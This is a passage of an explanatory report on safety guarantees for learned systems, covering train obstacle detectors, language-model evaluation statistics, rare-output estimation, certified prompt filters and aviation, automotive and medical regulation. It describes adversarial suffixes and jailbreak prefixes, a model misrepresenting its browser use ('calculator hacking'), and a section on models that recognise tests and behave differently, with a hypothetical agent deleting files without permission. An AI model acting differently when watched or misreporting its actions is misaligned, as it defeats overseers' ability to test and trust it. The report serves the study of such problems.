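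The combined failure rate also depends on whether the monitor and the detector fail on the same images. Suppose 1% of obstacles are unfamiliar, and the detector misses half of these while the monitor catches 80% of them. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.1% of all obstacles, which is the railway's whole allowance. If the detector misses every unfamiliar obstacle that the monitor misses, the share is 0.2%.

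### Separate estimates for each situation

A monitor that recognises fog is useful only if engineers know how well the detector works in fog. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose a method that divides the operating environment into situations and counts successes and failures separately for each. They tested a modern object detector, YOLOv12, on photographs taken from cars.

| Situation | People in the photographs | Found | Share found |
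|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 23% |

The overall figure does not show the poor result in fog. That result covers only 22 people, so its exact 95% interval is wide, from 8% to 45%, but even 45% is well below the overall figure. The interval assumes independent cases, so it should be wider if the 22 people appear in only a few photographs.

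CUBICS starts each situation with a prior equivalent to one success and one failure, so its estimate for fog at dawn or dusk is 25%. When a detector misses the only truck in fog at night, CUBICS estimates a success rate of 33% instead of zero and marks the figure as highly uncertain. It then weights the situations by how often they occur. The overall estimate for people is still 65%, but its stated uncertainty is about 21 times larger than that of a simple pooled count.

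In service, the system may not be able to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns a probability of 80% to clear weather and 20% to fog, CUBICS adds 0.8 of each success or failure to the count for clear weather and 0.2 to the count for fog. This weighting can hide differences between situations that the method should reveal. If the system gives the same 80-to-20 split for every observation, both situations end up with almost the same estimated failure rate. Herd and colleagues find a similar effect when they deliberately count clear-day results as fog results, which makes the detector look better in fog than it is.

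The paper applies the method to a single component and leaves combinations of components to future work. A railway could already use such estimates to decide under what conditions the detector may operate, for example by limiting the train's speed in fog until more tests are available.

### A simple fallback that takes over

Engineers can also build the system so that its safety doesn't depend on the learned controller. In this design, often called a Simplex architecture, the learned controller normally drives, and a switch transfers control to a simple controller that engineers have verified when necessary. For a train, the fallback could apply the brakes at a fixed strength, and engineers can use the barrier function v²/2 − d to show from which states the train stops in time.

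The learned controller can then be of any size, because the proof holds for any action the train can physically carry out. The proof must instead cover the switch, where several things can go wrong.

- It may act too late. Suppose the switch checks the state every 0.5 seconds and the brakes take 1.5 seconds to respond. At 20 m/s, a train that accelerates at 0.5 m/s² in the meantime covers 41 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs another 220.5 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to act while the obstacle is still at least 262 metres away, although the braking distance at 20 m/s is only 200.
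- The fallback's assumptions may fail. On wet leaves, the train may not achieve 1 m/s², so the proof has to use the weakest braking that can occur.
- Stopping may itself be dangerous, for example in a smoky tunnel. The railway has to define a safe state for each part of the line.
- The switch may hand control back too soon. Each return to the learned controller has to start from a state in which the fallback could still take over again.
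- The fallback may take over too often. A train that stops for every false alarm is safe but useless, so the railway also needs a limit on how often this happens.

The hardest problem for the train is that the switch needs the distance to the obstacle as an input. If the detector misses a cow and the monitor does not flag the image as unfamiliar, the switch receives no distance and the fallback never starts. A verified brake controller protects against a bad driving decision, but not against an obstacle that no sensor has reported.

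The railway can add a radar that triggers the brakes independently of the camera, but it then has to show how often both miss the same obstacle. It can also limit the train's speed. At 5 m/s, with the same delays and possible acceleration, the train needs 29 metres to stop instead of 262, so the sensors don't have to detect obstacles from as far away.

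## What can be guaranteed about language models and agents?

A developer who tests a language model on 10,000 prompts and finds no failures can be 95% confident that it fails on at most 3 in 10,000 prompts of the same kind. That limit still allows 300,000 failures in a billion prompts, and people query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026).

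A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get thousands of harmless answers and then a harmful one, so the failure rate depends on which prompts arrive and which answers the program draws. An agent is a language model that also acts, for example by editing files or sending messages, so its failure rate also depends on how its actions change the input it receives next.

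Exact proofs and randomised smoothing are of little use for language models. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that exact verifiers don't scale to these models, and that smoothing would multiply the computation needed for every answer. Hardly any useful worst-case claims about the models would be true anyway, so most available guarantees are statistical.

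### Error bars for evaluations

If a model answers a share s of n independent questions acceptably, the standard error of that share is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For a model that refuses 90% of 1,000 harmful requests, the interval is 90% ± 1.9 percentage points.

Questions often come in groups, such as several about the same passage of text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

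clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on the two questions, s̄ is the average score, and each pair counts in both orders. If a model tends to get all the questions about a passage right or all of them wrong, most of these products are positive and the error grows. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller analysed results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

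To test whether a new version of a model is safer than the old one, developers should compare their scores question by question, because both versions tend to fail on the same hard questions. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the paired comparison halves the variance of the measured difference, as doubling the number of questions would. Asking each question many times is less useful because it doesn't reduce the random error from the choice of questions.

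The standard error is also inaccurate on small tests. If a model passes all 20 questions, the formula gives an error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations in which they knew the true score. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval (a corrected formula) or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every score as equally likely. For 20 passes out of 20, both run from 84% to 100%. Miller's clustered standard errors were also unreliable on small tests, which matters because tests that need expert authors often have only tens or hundreds of questions.

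### Replaying real conversations

Error bars describe only the source that the questions came from. Developers often choose safety prompts because they are difficult, so a failure rate on those prompts isn't a failure rate in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how they sample from real use at OpenAI:

1. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
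2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. Another language model, with fixed instructions, counts the answers that fall into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour.
4. After release, they repeat the count on real conversations and compare.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate in actual use. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the method was right 92% of the time, while predictions based on those prompts were right 54% of the time.

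For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay and the real environment, which engineers can reduce.

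Replay can't reliably find very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Outsiders lack access to private conversations, but Williams and colleagues got useful forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Those forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

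### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested whether a program can estimate the probability of an output that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. The tests used three small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as English words or computer code. The task was to estimate how often a network would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next.

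To learn the true probabilities, they ran each network on 4.3 billion inputs from each source. They then chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs. They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling, as in the fog example, favours inputs that make the target more likely.
- Activation extrapolation studies the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs. One version splits the final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

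Importance sampling was more accurate than the other approach, and both beat plain sampling. But importance sampling requires finding inputs that produce the target output, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

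Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities before scoring the methods. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice, and they provide a score that doesn't need the adjustment. They also adapt multilevel splitting to the network's internal states. Their method did better on the one-layer and four-layer networks when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older extrapolation method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Both studies cover only single-token outputs from tiny networks, whereas a harmful answer or plan usually takes many tokens.

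Angell and colleagues study whole answers from much larger models. They estimate how often a fixed prompt gets a harmful answer. In one experiment, they asked five models 313 harmful questions without trying to trick them. The table shows the share of questions that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Parameters | One answer, always using the likeliest token | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
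| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so they use importance sampling here too. They add a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity that makes it refuse less often, sample answers from this unsafe version, and weight the harmful answers to correct for the change. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many samples to do this.

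These estimates depend heavily on the wording of the question. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% for the worst rewording. The comparison sample of 10,000 answers is too small to check the 1 in 8 million estimate, but the 28% estimate shows that a low rate for one wording guarantees little about the rate for another.

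The method requires the model's parameters and a reliable judge of harm. More recent methods relax some of these requirements. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts sampling toward partial answers that look more likely to end badly. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates rare-event probabilities for an agent on a fixed input.

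In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs only a model's answers, so they could also test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their program turns random numbers into strings of tokens and uses multilevel splitting to find the strings that cause extremely long answers, with as few as 200 runs. People don't write prompts this way, and the researchers warn that their results don't measure how often the models fail in use.

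### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

In a large deployment, much of the risk can come from a few unusually dangerous prompts that a small test will probably miss. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how dangerous the worst prompt will be. They measure the probability p of a harmful output for each test prompt, then examine how p rises among the most dangerous prompts. Their method assumes that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

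Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast is 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts and 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%, for 100,000. In practice, the trend is fitted to the ten most dangerous test prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values, gives conditions under which such a trend holds.

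Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's models with prompts that asked for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time. In most of these tests, "harmful output" meant one fixed sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers also gave accurate forecasts.

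These forecasts have the same weakness as RoMA's normal curve, because they assume that a trend continues where there are no data. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. They also assumed that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which fails when someone reads the model's refusals and tries again.

### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

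Researchers can certify a model of any size if they define a distribution of prompts that a program can sample from. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this for bias. Each sample is a set of prompts that are identical except for the demographic group they mention. A program adds a random prefix, which can be random tokens, a mixture of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training), or a jailbreak with small changes to its internal representation. A check then determines whether the answers treat the groups differently. If 45 of 50 samples are unbiased, for example, the exact 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result is 78% to 97%.

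*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, extends the approach to conversations of several turns. It certifies the probability that a model gives a catastrophic answer during such a conversation. The method arranges possible questions in a graph, and each conversation is a random path through it. In the most demanding version, the choice of the next question depends on how the conversation has gone so far. Another language model judges the answers, and the Clopper-Pearson method uses the count of catastrophic results to bound the probability (University of Washington, *How catastrophic is your LLM?*). Wang and colleagues report a lower bound of 70% for the worst of the leading models.

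If the judge is right, a high lower bound in that certificate proves that a model is unsafe, even when few real users would have such conversations. A low upper bound is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because it covers only conversations that the graph can produce and would not cover a new jailbreak published later.

*BEAVER* (2025) calculates the probabilities of answers instead of sampling them. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the exact probability of that answer. *BEAVER* explores possible answers and keeps one total for the probability of those that meet a rule and another for those that break it. If it has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 60% and unacceptable ones with 5%, the true failure probability for that prompt lies between 5% and 40%. The paper then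 samples 300 prompts per task to certify how much of a distribution is risky. It counts undecided prompts as safe, so the certified figure is also a lower bound on the risk. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also seeks proven lower bounds, because sampling can only give a lower bound of zero until it finds a harmful answer.

### Filters with a proven detection rate

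A developer can also put a filter in front of the model. Attackers often try to hide a harmful request by adding a string of odd tokens. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes a procedure, erase-and-check, that still flags such a request. To protect against up to 20 tokens added at the end, it runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

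One of those versions is the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, the procedure always blocks the prompt, whatever the attacker added. The proven detection rate therefore equals the filter's detection rate on ordinary harmful prompts. With Llama 2 as the filter, this was 92%, and the procedure let through 94% of safe prompts.

The number of versions the filter has to check rises quickly if the added tokens can be anywhere. For a 100-token prompt with up to 20 added tokens, it has to check 21 versions if the addition is at the end and 1,811 if it is a single block in any position. If three extra tokens may be scattered through the text, it has to check about 167,000. Each extra version is also another chance for a false alarm. The guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the model behind the filter, but it doesn't cover requests that an attacker rewords, translates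 or spreads over several messages.

Other filters have only a statistical guarantee. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the Clopper-Pearson method to bound the share of attacks that a model-based filter misses. *C-SafeGen* uses conformal methods to control risk while a model is writing its answer. The bound on missed attacks assumes that the test attacks are an independent sample of future ones, which will not hold once attackers study the filter.

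### Proofs about very small transformers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 transformers. Each has one layer and fewer than 10,000 parameters, about a millionth as many as Llama 3.1 in the table above. Its only task is to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

Four numbers with 64 possible values each give 64⁴, or 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can check every one and calculate the exact accuracy. Ten such numbers would give more than a billion billion inputs. A proof shorter than checking every input has to use an explanation of how the network works. These networks give most of their attention to the largest number and copy it to the output, so a proof can bound how much attention the smaller numbers could get in a whole class of inputs at once.

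The shorter proofs gave weaker bounds, but a more faithful explanation of the network made the bounds tighter. Gross and colleagues identify noise as the main obstacle. The parameters contain many small irregularities that no explanation accounts for, and a proof has to assume they add up in the worst possible way. Larger networks have far more of these irregularities. Their tasks are also harder to specify than finding a maximum, so even a perfect explanation of a chatbot would not determine what the proof should show.

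### When the model recognises the test

A test result applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test breaks this assumption, and a larger sample doesn't fix the problem. Suppose an agent never deletes files without permission in cases it classifies as tests, but does so in 1% of other cases. If it classifies 96% of test cases and 5% of real cases as tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.04%, while the rate in real use will be 0.95%, about 24 times higher.

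An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

A model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, and the figure doesn't show that this changed the model's behaviour or that the model tried to deceive anyone. The figure also covers only the institute's tests, not everyday use. But it leaves little evidence of how the model acts when the thought doesn't arise. That would happen in about 40 of 1,000 such tests, and even if the model passed all 40, the result would show only that its failure rate is below about 7%. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. Tests can overstate or understate how safely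 a model behaves, because a model that takes a scenario for a game may do things in it that it wouldn't do to real people.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. For replayed conversations, this rate and two other measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

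Agents are harder to test realistically because their tools respond to the state of real files and websites. Giving an unreleased agent the real tools could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses in coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model compared the real and imitated versions of each session and had to pick the real one. It initially picked the imitation 11.6% of the time. After the imitating model got access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

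A stronger model may still detect differences that this judge missed. No amount of realism can rule out a model whose behavior changes only in response to a signal that appears after release, just as black-box tests can't find the backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees that don't depend on how a model behaves in tests. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that a powerful AI system should have three things:

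- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof that people can check that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The proof may show that harm is impossible in the world model, or only that its probability is below some limit. It doesn't have to explain the network. For example, an AI system could propose a plan for running a power grid, and the verifier could check the plan before anyone carries it out. If the check fails, a simpler controller takes over, as in the Simplex architecture.

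Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols, and that strong guarantees about physical harm would require far more detailed models and measurements than anyone can obtain. Proving that a new molecule can't hurt anyone, for instance, would require an accurate model of the human body. Specifying "harm" is just as difficult, since nobody has a formula for it that covers everything an agent might do.

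Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that its supporters don't claim certainty about the real world. She argued that engineers already rely on approximate models for bridges and aircraft, and that a world model can include its own uncertainty and needs to cover only the task at hand. This is a good answer for power grids and trains, where engineers know the physics and can define failure. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose agent that writes to strangers and runs programs on the internet, because the world model would then have to cover how people will react.

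The emergency braking proof by Akinwande and colleagues has all three parts: an image generator with equations of motion, a rule against collisions, and a verifier. As of 2026, no one has published a comparable proof for a general-purpose language model. Verifiers have advanced the most of the three parts, and AI coding agents now help build them, as with Vibecheck, but a better verifier doesn't make a world model more accurate.

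### Proving the output instead of the model

Proving that one output of a model is correct is much easier than proving that the model always behaves well. Suppose a railway asks a language model to write a program that calculates a train's braking distance. The model also writes a proof, in a language such as Lean, that the result is never too short for any permitted speed and slope. A small, well-tested program then checks every step of the proof. This method works for a model of any size, even a deceptive one, because a false proof fails the check.

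The guarantee covers only what the specification states. If the specification for a list-sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. People therefore still have to read the specification, but it is often much shorter than the program. For the braking program, they also have to check that the formula suits the train's real brakes.

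*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies the same principle to agents. The agent proposes each action in a fixed format, and a separate program carries it out only if Lean can confirm that it meets stated conditions, such as that a file to be deleted is in a permitted folder. In a test on file operations, this check blocked 67% of the deliberately unsafe operations and none of the harmless deletions. A list of forbidden commands blocked 28% of the unsafe operations. The unsafe operations that passed the Lean check did so because the stated conditions didn't cover them, although every proof was valid.

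Many outputs have no exact specification. For these, Koomullil also tested a certificate that withholds an answer if the source documents contradict too much of it. It caught every contradiction inserted for the test and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other answers, but Koomullil had revised the hypotheses several times before the final run. Another language model decides whether a document contradicts a claim, and Lean checks only the arithmetic that combines these judgements. If the model overlooks a contradiction, the certificate will be formally valid even though the answer is wrong.

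## What evidence do regulators accept?

Regulators mostly accept records of how a manufacturer developed and tested a learned model, together with an argument that the whole product is safe. They seldom set a maximum failure rate for the model itself.

| | What the manufacturer has to show | In which environment | With what number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The learned part meets its requirements, and its developers followed an accepted process | The operational design domain (ODD) | Failure limits for aircraft functions, none for software alone |
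| Automated cars (UN and EU) | No unreasonable risk, usually judged against a careful human driver | The ODD | In the EU, a suggested limit of one death in 10 million hours |
| Medical devices (US) | The device is safe and effective, or equivalent to one already on the market | The intended use and patients | Agreed for each device |
| EU AI Act | "Appropriate" accuracy and robustness | The intended purpose | Chosen and declared by the manufacturer |

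### How aviation assures ordinary software

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. Engineers first work out what could happen if a function fails, and the worst outcome normally determines the software's assurance level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit for the function, per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 |
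| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |

The hourly limits apply to the function as a whole. For the software, engineers have to meet the development-process objectives in the last column. They write down the requirements, trace the code back to them, test each requirement and measure how much of the code the tests run. DO-178C gives no method for calculating a software failure rate, because the available methods weren't trusted at such low rates. Butler and Finelli's argument about testing explains why.

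Levy and Perl report that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software certified under DO-178C. That record depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software was following its designers' specification when it pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. DO-178C certification is good evidence that software meets its requirements, but much weaker evidence that the requirements are right.

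Learned models don't fit this process well. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers can't trace a network's parameters to individual requirements. Measuring code coverage doesn't help either, because every input runs through the whole network and a single test can reach 100%.

### The W-shaped process

EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean developed the W-shaped process to fill this gap. Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V, with design going down one side and testing coming up the other. The W adds another V in front for the learned model:

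1. Define the ODD and the performance the model must reach.
2. Collect data for training and testing, and check that they are complete and representative.
3. Train the model, then test it on data it has not seen.
4. Freeze the model and write an exact description of its calculations.
5. Turn the description into software for the aircraft's computer, following DO-178C.
6. Check that the installed version still meets the requirements from the first step.

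*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example. Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so operators add up cautious estimates of fuel, passengers and cargo. The paper's neural network instead estimates the weight at take-off from 14 quantities, such as speed and engine power, recorded twice a second for 25 time steps.

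The model's average error must be below 3% of the maximum take-off weight. There must also be a 99% probability that the true average error is within 5% of the measured one, so the true average could be as high as 3.15%. If the errors follow a bell curve around zero, about 1,500 independent take-offs are enough to show this, far fewer than a claim about rare failures would need.

The limit on average error can also miss rare failures. Suppose a network's estimate of a 10-tonne helicopter's weight is wrong by 200 kg on 99% of take-offs and by 3 tonnes on the other 1%. The average error is 228 kg, or 2.3%, so the network passes. It would fail a second requirement, that the estimates explain at least 80% of the variation in weight, only if take-off weights vary little. Engineers who use the estimate for safety warnings would need a separate limit on large errors.

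The installed software's output must also match the trained model's bit for bit, and the smallest possible rounding change in the inputs must not change the estimate by more than 0.1% of its range. Valot and colleagues also replaced some of the network's usual functions with simpler ones that keep intermediate values within fixed limits. They assume that the estimator needs level C, and their work demonstrates the process but is not an approval.

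### The first approvals

*ML meets aerospace*, a 2024 survey by Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, reported that commercial aircraft contained no AI components. Since then, regulators have started with functions that advise or warn the crew.

Collins Aerospace, a US equipment maker, chose a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot can ignore the recommendation, so the function is level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, describe how the company gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the network's design, its ODD, its training data and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. The agreement covers the method of showing compliance, and approving a particular product would be a further step. A Collins engineer quoted in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) said that reaching the agreement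 took over a year and that the company deliberately picked a modest function to test the process.

Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC (2025), went further in December 2025. It announced special rules for AI in aircraft, including neural networks, when it approved a system that warns pilots of an Embraer aircraft if they may run off the end of the runway. EASA approved the system for Embraer's E2 airliners in July 2026 (AIN, *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA*, 2026). In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois had named such warnings as a likely first AI application in Europe. AIN mentions only "predictive algorithms", so it is unclear how much of the system is learned.

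None of this shows that a learned model can be used for a level A function. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes from earlier work that conventional assurance can work up to level C for selected learned functions, such as reading runway signs, but is insufficient above that. The train's obstacle detector would be much harder than any of these cases, because a driverless train has no equivalent of a pilot to notice a missed warning.

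### Aviation rules still in draft

The joint standard for learned components, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is not finished. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing the standard, reports about 1,800 comments from one ballot and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026. The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before installation, and only up to level C.

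EASA can already handle early applications under its special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). In November 2025 it published its first proposed AI rules, which cover systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation.

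In June 2026, EASA also released a third version of its concept paper, which sets out its thinking ahead of formal rules. EASA (2026) says this version adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", where nobody may be present during the operation. Guidance on such systems doesn't mean EASA will approve them soon. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no learned components at levels A and B.

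EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, asks for evidence that a system works "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain", but sets no common failure rate. In its earlier guidance, EASA also asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds. The MLEAP project found these inconclusive for deep networks, so applicants have to rely mainly on tests with fresh data.

The FAA's main objection to the draft standard is that it focuses too much on how engineers develop a model and too little on the model they install. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects evidence of the installed model's precision, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to input changes, and behavior inside and outside its ODD, and of whether the data cover all valid inputs. This list is closer to a set of guarantees, but the applicant still proposes the numerical values.

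### Road vehicles and the safety case

Standards for automated driving rely on a safety case, a structured argument that a product is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. For the train, the top claim might be that the risk of hitting a person is tolerable on one particular line. It could rest on four smaller claims:

- The detector misses at most 1 obstacle in 1,000 within its ODD. The evidence is a test on 2,995 obstacles without a miss.
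- The train leaves automatic mode when conditions fall outside the ODD. The evidence is a test of the runtime monitor.
- The train can stop within the distance at which the detector works. The evidence is a calculation and brake tests.
- The railway will notice if new kinds of obstacle appear. The evidence is a plan for reviewing incidents.

An assessor then looks for gaps. For example, the 2,995 obstacles might all have been large, or the monitor might fail in the same fog as the detector.

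The UL 4600 standard, first published in the United States in 2020, lists what the safety case for an autonomous product must cover and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no minimum performance on the road. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working camera failing to detect a dark coat at night. It requires engineers to make known dangerous situations acceptably safe and to search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets criteria they have justified. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies similar reasoning to AI components in road vehicles, including their training data and the argument that they are safe.

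These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The United States does not require federal approval before a car is sold, so manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal standards.

Under the UN rules, which many other countries apply, an authority must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold. UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping on motorways, uses a model of a human driver as a benchmark. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches full braking of 0.774 g after another 0.6 seconds. If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car cuts in at 30 km/h, the model driver avoids a collision when the gap is at least about 17 metres, so the automated car must too. This worst-case requirement is precise, but it covers only situations simple enough to put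 into a formula.

A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving in general. In January 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed on a draft and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which had planned to vote on it in June. Manufacturers would need an audited system for managing safety, a safety case, track and road tests, and monitoring after release. The draft again uses a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark and doesn't set a single failure rate for all vehicles.

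The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles gives one death in 10 million hours of operation as an example of an acceptable limit, though manufacturers may justify another measure. Showing from driving alone, with 95% confidence, that a car meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is about 750 million miles, nearly three times what Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. A manufacturer therefore can't show this with road tests before release and has to argue from simulation and the car's design.

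### Medical devices and planned updates

Medicine comes closest to testing a learned model against a numerical target before use. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor reading the image. In a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, it was correct for 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of the others. Only about 200 of the patients had disease that severe, so the first figure is uncertain by roughly five percentage points either way.

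Screening software can be acceptable even if it misses one in eight patients with the disease, because many people with diabetes otherwise skip the examination, and a patient it misses can return for another test a year later. The same miss rate would be unacceptable for the train. The FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks for a particular use, so a universal threshold would make little sense.

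Most AI devices instead reach the US market after the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often by comparing the two on stored images. The older device serves as the benchmark, so any weakness in its original test carries over to the new device.

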